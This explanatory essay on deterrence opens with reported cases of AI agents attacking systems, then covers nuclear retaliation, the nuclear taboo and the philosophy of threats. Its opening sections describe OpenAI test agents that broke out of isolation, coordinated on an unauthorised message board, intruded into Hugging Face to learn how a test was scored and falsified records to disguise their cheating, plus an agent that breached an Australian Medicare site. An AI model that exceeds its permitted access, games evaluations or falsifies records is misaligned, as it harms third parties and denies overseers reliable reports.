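Investigators have already had to reconstruct an attack by AI agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, and had not told them to attack anyone.

Hugging Face, the victim of an intrusion, worked out what had happened before it knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to a system of autonomous AI agents. The company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But it did not know which model had powered the agents. It could have been a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or one that anyone could download.

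OpenAI did not know who was responsible either. According to its technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about other activity on OpenAI's systems prompted an investigation, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

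Hugging Face and OpenAI identified the source about a week after the attack ended, by comparing their records. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI on its own, but it could not have learned from its own logs what the agents had been trying to do or what their developer had known.

To help answer the first of these questions, OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

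This access mattered because the victim's logs alone could not have distinguished between two possible motives, or ruled out that a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to the test they were taking. METR concluded that they already had a way to produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate.

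The agents had tried to falsify the records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined contained false entries, all of them small. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents were trying to fool the automated scoring system and seldom seemed to want to deceive humans. Agents that set out to mislead investigators might do much more damage to the evidence. METR also had so much material that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable".

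METR's independence had limits as well. It took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information from the published version. METR said it had marked every important removal. It did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had handled its own investigation.

Those omissions matter for punishment, because knowing whose agents carried out the attack does not show how far their developer was at fault. According to OpenAI's report, a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test on 27 June, and staff traced it to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI admits that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The company did not publish the instructions it had given the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent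 firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and a court could demand evidence that the company did not volunteer.

This case was fairly easy because the victim had detailed logs and the developer cooperated once it realised what had happened. A government that had ordered such an attack could have destroyed its records and denied everything.

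### The Medicare breach

Another OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June 2026, and the government did not notice. The site published statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent got in early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data.

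OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of earlier agent runs. It waited until 10 September to tell the government, by emailing an address where the public reports security problems. Government staff saw the message the next day and took until 15 September to confirm the weakness the agent had found. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email and three months after the breach.

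The harm was small. According to Fortune's *Expressed my disappointment* (2026), the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, and the deputy prime minister called the data "not particularly sensitive". But officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed them on 22 September. The government opened an inquiry into whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why the country's security agencies had missed the breach.

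Almost everything the government first knew about the breach came from OpenAI, the company it might prosecute. Without OpenAI's email, the government might never have learned of the breach, and a company that had broken in on purpose would have had no reason to report it.

Even after an accident, a company may prefer to keep quiet. Suppose it believes that a breach has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, and that the penalty would be 100 whether or not it confessed. The expected penalty is then 10 if it stays silent and 100 if it confesses. To get companies to report such breaches, a government would have to reduce the penalty for a reported breach to less than 10 or punish concealment separately. If the penalty for a concealed breach were 500, the expected penalty for silence would be 50, and companies would have reason to report whenever the penalty for a reported breach was below 50.

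A reduced penalty for confessing should not be available for every breach, because a developer that trained a prohibited model on purpose could report it, accept the lighter penalty and keep what it had learned. METR faced a milder version of this difficulty when its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this worry had influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, but stood by their conclusions.

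## Nuclear retaliation that survives a first strike

A victim that knows who attacked it can punish the attacker only if it still has the means. In a nuclear war this is far from certain, because the attacker would probably aim first at the weapons the victim would use to retaliate. Survivable retaliation, which strategists also call a second-strike capability, is a capacity for punishment that the prohibited act cannot destroy.

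A surprise nuclear attack could destroy a nuclear-armed rival's cities, air bases and missile silos. But if a few of the rival's missile submarines were still at sea, their crews could then destroy the attacker's cities or armed forces. A government that foresees this has a strong reason not to strike, even if it could destroy everything it aimed at.

Retaliation can target an enemy's leaders and military forces instead of its cities. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan argues that dictators may care little about their civilians but are likely to care about their military power, their hold on government and their own lives. He wants the United States to threaten those instead, partly because an enemy might dismiss a threat to kill millions of civilians as a bluff.

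### What would be left after an attack

Wohlstetter argued in his RAND paper that deterring an attack means being able "to strike back in spite of it", so the weapons that matter are those that would survive the attack. He was disagreeing with the many commentators in the 1950s who assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other.

The journalist Richard Rovere imagined a Soviet Union with 10,000 missiles facing an America with only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and thought a Soviet attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that this assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the United States kept the bombers in ten separate, extremely strong shelters, he put each one's chance of surviving at about one in a million. The editor who introduced a 1959 reprint of the RAND paper wrote that a country should count "what we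 would have left" after an attack, rather than what it has.

Buying more bombers would not have solved the problem. A squadron of heavy bombers and its supporting aircraft cost about $500 million over five years, but a single Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter estimated that the attacker would have a cost advantage of about ten to one.

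Surviving the attack was only one of six hurdles that he thought a retaliatory force had to clear:

| Hurdle | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably in peacetime | Armed air patrols and missiles on trucks increase the risk of accidents |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on the ground get little warning of missiles fired from the sea |
| Decide to retaliate and pass on the order | The enemy may jam radio signals or destroy communication centres |
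| Reach enemy territory | Most American bombers needed refuelling or foreign bases |
| Get past enemy defences | Small missiles can carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target | Strong shelters could raise the number of weapons needed against a city from 5 to about 60 |

A simplified calculation combines some of these hurdles by multiplying the number of warheads by the share that clears each one. Take one country with 1,000 warheads at exposed bases and another with 100 on submarines. The percentages are invented:

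| | Exposed bases | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the attack | 1,000 | 100 |
| Survive | 2%, leaving 20 | 60%, leaving 60 |
| Crews receive the order to fire | 90%, leaving 18 | 80%, leaving 48 |
| Get past enemy defences | 50%, leaving 9 | 50%, leaving 24 |

The country with a tenth of the warheads could retaliate with almost three times as many as the other, but it could lose this advantage. If the attacker built better defences that let only 10 percent of warheads through, about five of the submarines' warheads would arrive. None would arrive if the attacker cut off all communication with the submarines and their crews could not fire without an order.

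Averages can also hide the chance that nothing survives. If a country has one submarine at sea and its enemy has an even chance of sinking it, the country has only an even chance of being able to retaliate. With ten submarines, each facing the same risk independently, the chance that the enemy sinks them all is less than one in a thousand. But the risks may not be independent, because an enemy that discovered how to track one submarine might be able to track all ten.

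Even severe retaliation might not deter every attacker. Wohlstetter pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered well. Soviet leaders who expected to lose far fewer might strike anyway, particularly if they feared that the United States was about to attack. In some crises, they might judge waiting to be riskier than striking.

### How nuclear weapons survive

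Submarines are now the most survivable part of the American arsenal because an enemy has to find them before it can attack them. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads. Eight to ten of its 14 missile submarines are usually at sea, with about 90 warheads each.

Eight submarines at sea would carry about 720 warheads. If a surprise attack destroyed every other American nuclear weapon and three of the eight submarines, the remaining five would carry about 450. Even if nine in ten of those failed to reach their targets, about 45 would arrive. A common type of American submarine warhead yields 90 kilotons, about six times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The retaliation might not all come at once, because only four or five submarines are normally ready to fire immediately, and others might need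 hours or days.

Weapons on land depend on dispersal, hardening and warning to survive a first strike. The United States has 400 long-range missiles in underground concrete silos spread across five states. Each missile carries one warhead, so an attacker would have to use at least one warhead for every warhead it destroyed, and more if some missed. Bomber crews practise for a crisis by flying to small, scattered airfields, including some in Canada. Spreading out the bombers gives an enemy more places to attack, although an enemy with enough long-range missiles could hit many of them at once.

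Early warning gives bombers time to take off, and their commanders can recall them if the alarm is false, but nobody can reliably recall a missile. A government that wants to fire its silo missiles before the enemy's warheads land must therefore make an irreversible decision within minutes, on evidence that may be wrong. Submarines reduce this pressure because their crews can wait until it is certain that an attack has taken place.

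According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Nuclear Modernization Programs* (2026), the U.S. armed services will spend at least $516 billion on new missiles, bombers and submarines, and at least $430 billion more to operate and maintain them.

### How an attacker could prevent retaliation

Silos offer less protection now that weapons are more accurate. Sagan notes that half the warheads from an early American submarine missile would have exploded more than a mile from their targets. Modern weapons land much closer. Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that accuracy, better sensors and smaller arsenals have made disarming attacks far more feasible than in the later Cold War. In 2006 they modelled an American first strike on Russia, using the methods earlier analysts had used to show that such an attack would fail, and found that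 it could destroy the whole Russian arsenal.

A leader would need great confidence in such a model to act on it. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and the chances were independent, three would survive on average, and the chance of destroying all 300 would be only about 5 percent. Lieber and Press acknowledge that many countries could make their forces much harder to destroy, given time and motivation. Responding to related work by Lieber and Press, the MIT scientists Carr and MacDonald agreed that many of the technologies were improving, but saw too little evidence that this made an arms race "nearly inevitable". Sagan still considers the Russian and Chinese forces secure, but not North Korea's small arsenal.

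Missile defence is most useful to a country that strikes first. A system that could stop 50 warheads would make little difference against 1,000, but it might stop all the retaliation if a first strike had left only 40. According to Kristensen (2026), Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence is a real future risk to the credibility of their retaliation. Sagan expects a Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm American defences, but thinks even moderately effective defences could limit the damage from a North Korean attack.

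An attacker could also target the people and equipment that pass on the order to fire. American crews control 450 silos, 50 of them without missiles, from 45 launch centres, so destroying the centres would take far fewer warheads than destroying the silos. If the centres are lost, air force crews can launch the missiles from navy aircraft. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 AND CRISIS INSTABILITY* describes nuclear command, control and communications systems as especially exposed to recent advances in accuracy and sensing. AI may add to these threats, for example by helping an attacker search for submarines.

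Governments can still retaliate after an attack on their leaders if they have already given others the authority to do so. Each British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Delegating authority makes retaliation harder for an attacker to prevent, but it can also make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. Wohlstetter raised a similar concern about forces that depend on highly decentralised control.

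Vulnerable weapons can encourage the attack they are supposed to deter. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has reason to fire them as soon as it thinks an attack is coming. Its enemy knows this and so has more reason to strike early.

### Whom retaliation protects

Retaliation is most likely when the victim has survivable nuclear weapons of its own. It is less likely after an attack on an ally, because the ally's protector would have to risk its own cities. Wohlstetter reported that by 1958 America's European allies feared that Soviet missiles had made the United States unable or unwilling to retaliate on their behalf.

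Officials who agree to retaliate may still disagree about how. Sagan describes a secret Obama administration war game in which a single Russian nuclear missile struck a NATO airbase in the Baltics. One group of officials chose a conventional attack on Russian forces. A more senior group preferred nuclear strikes on military targets in Belarus, which had taken no part in the attack. Sagan thought the first group had the better strategy. A conventional response threatens a smaller penalty, but an enemy might find that threat easier to believe.

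A country with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally cannot credibly threaten nuclear retaliation. Its attacker might still fear sanctions, foreign intervention or the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, but these penalties are less certain and probably smaller.

Retaliation also deters less when the attacker is already facing disaster. Lieber and Press argue that in peacetime almost any course is better than starting a nuclear war, but that a leader who is losing a conventional war may find restraint more dangerous than using nuclear weapons. Such a leader might use a few to frighten the other side into stopping. For about three decades, NATO planned to do this if Soviet forces overwhelmed its armies in Europe.

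Threats of retaliation may fail against a leader who expects to lose power and probably die if the war continues. In a numerical example, that outcome is a loss of 100. Using a nuclear weapon has a 30 percent chance of forcing a ceasefire, which would reduce the loss to zero, and a 70 percent chance of bringing retaliation, which would leave it at 100. The expected loss from using the weapon is 70, which is less than 100, so the leader uses it. If the other side offered safe exile, and the leader valued this as a loss of only 50, holding back would be better. Lieber and Press mention such a "golden parachute", though they expect leaders to accept it more readily if the United States can also destroy their weapons.

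Winston Churchill acknowledged this gap in 1955, when he warned that the deterrent did not cover "lunatics" or dictators in the mood of Hitler in his last days. Michael Krepon recalls in Arms Control Wonk's *Can Nuclear Deterrence Last?* (2011) that Iklé quoted this warning. Iklé complained in 1973 that nuclear strategists were ignoring the gap.

### Why no one has used nuclear weapons since 1945

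No country has used nuclear weapons in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Fear of retaliation plausibly explains the restraint between the United States and the Soviet Union, which each had thousands of warheads and went through several dangerous crises without fighting each other directly. But nuclear-armed states have fought many countries that could not retaliate in kind. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, nor did the Soviet Union in Afghanistan or Britain in the Falklands.

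The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a nuclear taboo, a belief that using these weapons is wrong whatever the military advantage. In her account, the taboo was still developing during the Korean War and had become strong by the 1991 Gulf War. It could explain why leaders held back against enemies that had no nuclear weapons. Fear of retaliation may also have played a part in some of these wars, since North Korea and North Vietnam had powerful allies, but Argentina had no nuclear-armed ally to defend it.

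Leaders may also have doubted that the weapons would help them win. Guerrilla forces offer few large targets, and an army may not want to capture land that it has contaminated. Scientists who advised the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam and concluded in 1967 that they would bring no decisive advantage. They added that American forces would fare very badly if the enemy obtained such weapons and replied. Doubts about the weapons' usefulness are therefore hard to separate from fear of retaliation, which was one reason for those doubts.

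Whether deterrence holds also depends on luck. Weiner argues in *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence* that many accounts of the Cold War give leaders too much credit for events they did not control. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy and his advisers did not know that Soviet nuclear weapons on the island were already usable. A year earlier, an American bomber had accidentally dropped two hydrogen bombs over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and Weiner writes that they probably should have exploded. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not report an attack, and Weiner thinks another officer probably would have.

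Iklé also attributed the absence of nuclear war largely to luck, according to Krepon. He argued for giving up plans for rapid retaliation because they leave no time to check whether an attack is real. A country whose forces can survive a first strike can give up such plans, since it can still retaliate later. Petrov's false alarm was dangerous partly because Soviet leaders might have thought they had to fire their missiles before losing them.

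Luck mainly explains why accidents and misunderstandings did not lead to war, but it does not explain why leaders decided against deliberate attacks. The threat of retaliation may have prevented those attacks, though keeping weapons ready to fire also created some of the opportunities for accidents.

The record since 1945 is too short to settle how safe deterrence is. If the chance of nuclear use had been 5 percent every year, the chance of getting through 81 years without it would have been less than 2 percent. At 1 percent a year, it would have been about 44 percent. Eight decades without nuclear war are therefore strong evidence against a very high average risk, but they are compatible with a risk that would make nuclear war likely over the next century.

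Fear of retaliation is the most convincing explanation for restraint between nuclear rivals, whose leaders had obvious reasons to fear it and spent enormous sums preparing for it. The taboo against nuclear use and doubts about the weapons' military value better explain restraint in wars against countries without nuclear weapons. These explanations are compatible, and there is no way to test what would have happened during the Cold War without one of these factors.

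### Surveys of the taboo

Researchers have tested the taboo against using nuclear weapons by asking people whether they would support a nuclear strike in an imaginary war. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judged them largely by their military usefulness.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) varied the death tolls on both sides in more detail. In late 2024, 2,957 American adults read a news story in which Iran had attacked the United States and the two countries were fighting a ground war. The United States expected to win, but could end the war sooner by dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Some respondents read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million. The number of American troops expected to die if the ground war continued ranged from 100 to 40,000,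 and one version of the story gave no number.

About 14 percent of respondents preferred the smaller strike when the story gave no number for American deaths, and 50 percent did when it predicted 40,000. Support for killing 2 million civilians rose from about 15 to 36 percent. Even when the ground war would kill only 100 Americans, more than a fifth of respondents preferred a nuclear strike.

People's answers also depended on which options they were offered. Respondents who had first considered only the larger strike could later choose among the larger strike, the smaller one and the ground war. Support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, mostly because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison. One respondent described it as "kind of like a bargain". A president given a list of military options by advisers might react the same way.

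These results are hard to reconcile with an absolute taboo, but respondents still chose the ground war about 70 percent of the time overall. The taboo and the fear of consequences overlapped even in a survey. Many respondents objected to killing civilians or to nuclear weapons as such, while others worried that a strike would turn the world against the United States or encourage other countries to use their own weapons.

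The story's summary did not mention Iranian nuclear weapons, so the experiment reveals little about how people respond to the threat of retaliation. Experiments in the United States and India described in Lawfare have the same limitation, because none of the imagined targets had nuclear weapons. In those experiments, between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried it out.

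*Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the survey evidence impressive but contested, and criticises the theory behind it. A president, unlike members of the public answering questions online, would be responsible for the deaths and might face disobedience. According to the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, a significant number of Americans with military training regard nuclear use as a war crime, especially if the United States has not suffered a nuclear attack first. A taboo among the officers who would carry out the order could matter even if most voters did not share it.

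### The warnings to Russia in 2022

The war in Ukraine provided the clearest recent test of a threat to punish nuclear use. Ukraine had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s and had no treaty ally bound to defend it. Vladimir Putin put Russia's nuclear forces on alert in February 2022, at the start of the full-scale invasion. In September, after Ukrainian forces broke through near Kharkiv, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that this was not a bluff. Days later Russia claimed to annex four Ukrainian regions, including land it did not control.

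On 25 September Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, said that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences" for Russia and that American officials had privately given Moscow more detail. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone in October. On 14 November William Burns, the director of the CIA, met his Russian counterpart in Ankara and repeated the warning. The American government never said publicly what the consequences would be. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, suggested that NATO would destroy Russian forces in Ukraine with conventional weapons.

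The threat met several of the conditions for deterrence. American officials communicated it repeatedly. A Russian nuclear strike on Ukraine would have been easy to detect and attribute, and it would have left American forces intact. The main doubt was whether the United States would risk a wider war for a country it had no treaty obligation to defend.

Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but there is no direct evidence that the warnings were the reason. Burns said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use in the autumn of 2022. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that American intelligence had put the chance at about 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops around Kherson. Those troops withdrew across the Dnipro river in November, so the encirclement that most worried American officials did not happen.

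Other pressures also weighed against a Russian nuclear strike. In early November, China's president, Xi Jinping, publicly opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons. Ukrainian troops were spread along a very long front, where a single small weapon might have achieved little. Putin said in late October that a nuclear strike would make no political or military sense. He may have meant it, or he may have been backing down without admitting that the warnings had worked. He may also never have intended to use nuclear weapons. The episode is consistent with successful deterrence, but proving it would require Russian records or testimony.

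The war is equally hard to interpret from the Russian side. Weiner notes that some analysts credit nuclear weapons with stopping Russia from attacking supply routes in NATO countries, and with keeping NATO troops out of Ukraine. She objects that Putin's threats did not stop NATO countries from sending Ukraine increasingly sophisticated weapons. Whether the threats succeeded depends on what Putin wanted them to prevent, which outsiders can only infer.

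### Why nuclear first use suits punishment

The threat of retaliation can deter nuclear first use because the act is visible, the attacker is usually easy to identify, the punisher can survive the strike, and retaliation can spoil the attacker's gain. Deterrence is weaker when one of these conditions is missing, as when the bomb is hidden on a ship, the rival's arsenal is vulnerable, or the attacking leader would otherwise die.

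A secret AI project is harder to notice than a nuclear attack, and its gain is harder to take away. But training a model does not destroy anyone's army or economy, so rivals that discovered the project early could still punish it. An AI system powerful enough to disable every rival would be more like a successful disarming strike, which would both secure the attacker's gain and destroy the victim's ability to retaliate.

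## Whether anyone punishes once the harm is done

A government whose weapons survive an attack may still decide not to use them. By then the threat of retaliation has failed to prevent the attack, and carrying it out would not bring back the dead and could provoke a second attack. An attacker who expects the victim to reason this way has much less to fear than the size of the victim's arsenal suggests.

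Suppose a violator would gain 10 from an act, but retaliation would make the violator lose 100 and the victim lose another 20. If the violator believed the threat, it would hold back. But once the act is over, retaliating would only add to the victim's losses, so a victim that considers only future consequences does nothing. The violator foresees this and goes ahead. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction because it starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

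Sanctions raise the same difficulty. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford, 2011) cites the legal scholar Andrew Guzman's argument that sanctions hurt the countries that impose them as well as their target, so each country would rather others imposed them. This is one reason to share Iklé's doubt that governments would keep up a punishment for long.

A punisher has less reason to follow through when the violation is irreversible. If the violator can still undo what it did, the punisher can keep up the pressure until it does, and so gets something in return for the losses that punishing brings. If nobody can undo the act, the punisher needs some other reason to accept those losses, such as preventing the next violation.

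### Making a threat hard to withdraw

The best-known remedies come from Thomas Schelling. In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), he pointed out that a threat can work even if carrying it out would be disastrous for both sides, as long as the other side believes it. He borrowed an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police because he carries explosives and they believe he would set them off.

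Fanatics can make such threats easily, but most governments cannot. Schelling thought the United States should instead get into positions where it could not avoid reacting, or where failing to react would be too damaging. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it has to fight because it cannot retreat, and an enemy that sees the bridge burning knows this.

West Berlin was his main example. The 7,000 American soldiers there were too few to stop the Soviet army, but their deaths could have made it almost impossible for the United States to stay out of the war, which made the commitment believable. The western allies had made a vaguer commitment to the city as a whole, and chose to interpret it leniently when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

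Reputation can also give the punisher a reason to act. Schelling argued that American threats depended on one another, because Soviet leaders who saw the United States back down in one place would stop believing its threats elsewhere. If punishing a violation would do the punisher 20 units of harm, but letting it pass would invite later violations that do it 30, the punisher does better to punish, even though punishment can't undo the first violation.

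A punisher will act to protect its reputation only if it expects a future in which that reputation matters. A country that has lost most of its cities may not. A government that discovers a rival's secret AI model would usually still have other agreements to protect, unless the model was powerful enough to make those agreements worthless. A country can also weaken its reputation by promising too much. Schelling warned that if Congress promised to defend every small piece of the world, it would "cheapen the currency".

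Schelling called his third remedy a threat that leaves something to chance. In an example on History News Network, two people are tied together at the edge of a cliff, and the one who holds out longer wins a prize. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can dance closer and closer to the edge.

A threat to create a small risk of war can be easier to believe than a threat of certain war. Suppose two sides dispute a city worth 50 to the defender and 30 to the attacker, and war would do each side 1,000 units of harm on the same scale. The defender would not choose certain war to keep the city. But a step that created a 4 percent risk of war would do each side 40 units of harm on average, which is less than the city is worth to the defender and more than it is worth to the attacker.

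The method suits an ongoing crisis, because the attacker can end the risk by backing down. After an irreversible act, the attacker can no longer back down, so the victim gains little by creating more risk. The attacker still has to consider that anger, confusion or a local commander might cause retaliation that nobody would choose calmly. Schelling observed that even a responsible government finds it hard "to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance".

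### Intending a pointless retaliation

If only a sincere threat will deter, a government has to intend something that it would have no reason to do. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, asked whether this is possible. He imagined a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by really intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would expose a bluff. The intention would very probably prevent the attack, and retaliation would do little or no more harm than the attack itself. But if the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might endanger the human race, so the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

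Kavka concluded that it could be right to intend an act that would be wrong to carry out. Most moral philosophers had assumed that intending a wrong act is itself wrong. For example, we blame someone who plans a murder even if the victim dies of a heart attack first. Kavka replied that intentions usually matter because they lead to acts, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it deters them, the intended act is never carried out.

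He then argued that a rational and morally good person could not form such an intention, and so is "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". Intending an act takes more than wanting the benefits of the intention. The person also needs reasons for the act itself, or at least no overwhelming reasons against it.

Kavka's later "toxin puzzle" shows that the difficulty does not depend on morality. A rich eccentric who is very good at reading minds will pay you a million dollars tonight if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow morning. The toxin would make you miserably ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You keep the money whether or not you drink it. In the morning you will have no reason to drink it, and since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

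The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it is rational to adopt an intention, it is rational to carry it out, even when doing so makes things worse at the time. On this view, a nation that rationally adopted a policy of retaliation would be rational to retaliate. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) sets out an objection by Mark Vorobej. The most useful disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but after one it is to refrain. Someone who could adopt the first disposition because it was useful should be able to switch to the second for the same reason.

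Gauthier eventually gave up his defence of nuclear retaliation. In *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) he argued instead that it is rational to honour a commitment only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. For example, if we are both farmers, I might promise to help with your harvest if you help with mine first. When my turn comes I would rather stay at home, but even after helping you I am better off than if we had both worked alone, so I should keep my promise.

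Threats usually fail this test. Suppose the same farmers share a lane, and I threaten to let it fall into disrepair if you stop helping to maintain it. If you stop anyway and I carry out the threat, I lose the use of the lane. I would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane alone.

A general policy of making threats can still be rational, because the gains when threats work may exceed the losses when they fail. Suppose a government threatens sanctions against ten possible violators. It gains 20 for each one that complies and loses 50 for each one it sanctions. If nine comply, it gains 180, and after punishing the tenth it is still 130 better off than with no policy. But if punishing the tenth meant losing 10,000, the gains from the other nine could not make up for it. Gauthier called this kind of threat "apocalyptic" and concluded that a rational person could not sincerely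 make one.

Sanctions are easier to justify by this test than nuclear retaliation, which could destroy everything the policy had protected. A government that thinks only about the future could still keep the 180 and avoid spending the 50 by not punishing. Gauthier's argument gives it a reason to punish only if it judges its conduct as a whole.

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, rejected Gauthier's original argument. He thought it could be right to form the intention to retaliate and wrong to act on it, without contradiction, because these are separate acts at different times. MacIntosh suggested instead that a rational person in this position should change their preferences so that they want to retaliate. A government might do something similar by giving command to officers who would want revenge.

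Lewis also denied that the paradox applied to real nuclear weapons. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, how many missiles the enemy still had, or whether more were coming. A counterattack might destroy those missiles or stop the war. It might also be useless, but nobody could be sure of this at the time. Lewis argued that intending to strike back only when it might do some good would be frightening enough to provide "deterrence galore".

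The philosopher Anthony Kenny was less convinced, arguing in *The Logic of Deterrence* that a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would not serve even its own interests by retaliating. Lewis's argument is stronger than Kenny's for a limited attack, which leaves the victim with a good deal to protect. It weakens as the destruction becomes more complete. Lewis accepted that answering an all-out attack with an all-out salvo could only be vengeance, but he doubted that anyone would recognise such an attack in time.

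### Orders prepared before an attack

Some governments have ordered their forces in advance to resist an attack. Schelling mentions a Norwegian directive of 1949 that told officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it. They were to treat any order to stop as false, and to keep resisting even if the enemy threatened to bomb the country. In April 1940 the Swiss army gave every soldier a similar instruction, which described any order not to fight as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought the main purpose was discipline and morale, but that such orders would also make resistance more credible to an enemy who knew of them.

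Britain's letters of last resort give the commanders of its missile submarines the prime minister's orders on nuclear retaliation. The four letters are handwritten and identical. According to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*, each letter is kept in a safe inside another safe. The commander would open it only after losing contact with the chain of command. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

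The letters' contents are therefore unknown. The Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last Resort and MAD Ethics* lists four options that a prime minister is commonly thought to have:

- fire at particular targets
- do not fire
- let the commander decide
- hand the submarine over to an ally

The UK Defence Journal traces this list to *The Human Button*, a 2008 BBC radio documentary. In July 2026, after Andy Burnham became Britain's prime minister, the journalist Tom Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence what the options were. The ministry replied that it held no information on them, as Pashby reported in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*.

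The letters allow the submarines to receive a decision after an attack has killed everyone entitled to make one, but they do much less to guarantee that the decision will be to retaliate. An enemy cannot read the letter, so its contents have no effect on whether the enemy attacks. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless can threaten it publicly and forbid it in the letter without risking their reputation. But the enemy cannot rule out an order to fire. If the enemy would lose 1,000 from British retaliation and thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the letter orders it, the expected penalty is still 300.

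The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, often known in the West as the Dead Hand, which entered service in 1985. The American nuclear expert Bruce Blair described it publicly in 1993. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who had worked on it, and from the journalist David Hoffman.

In their accounts, Soviet leaders could switch the system on during a crisis. A small crew in a deep bunker would then watch for sensor reports of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the military leadership. If both occurred, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles.

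Hoffman reports that Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter but that the leadership chose to keep people in the bunker. In other descriptions, the machine has a larger role, and the exact procedure remains secret. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

Perimeter makes retaliation more likely than the letters do, since the leaders have already given permission and the crew has been chosen and trained to act on it. But a few officers would still have to launch the rockets, knowing their country had probably been destroyed. The Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could not add much to deterrence. Yarynich thought its real value was to reassure Soviet leaders. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if they were killed could wait to see whether a warning was false.

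### Evidence on who would retaliate

Politicians have differed on whether they would retaliate. According to the Prindle Institute, James Callaghan is the only former prime minister to have said what he would have done. He said he would have retaliated as a last resort and regretted it for the rest of his life. Denis Healey, a defence secretary whom Harold Wilson had named to make the decision if Wilson was dead, said in the BBC documentary that he would not have ordered retaliation.

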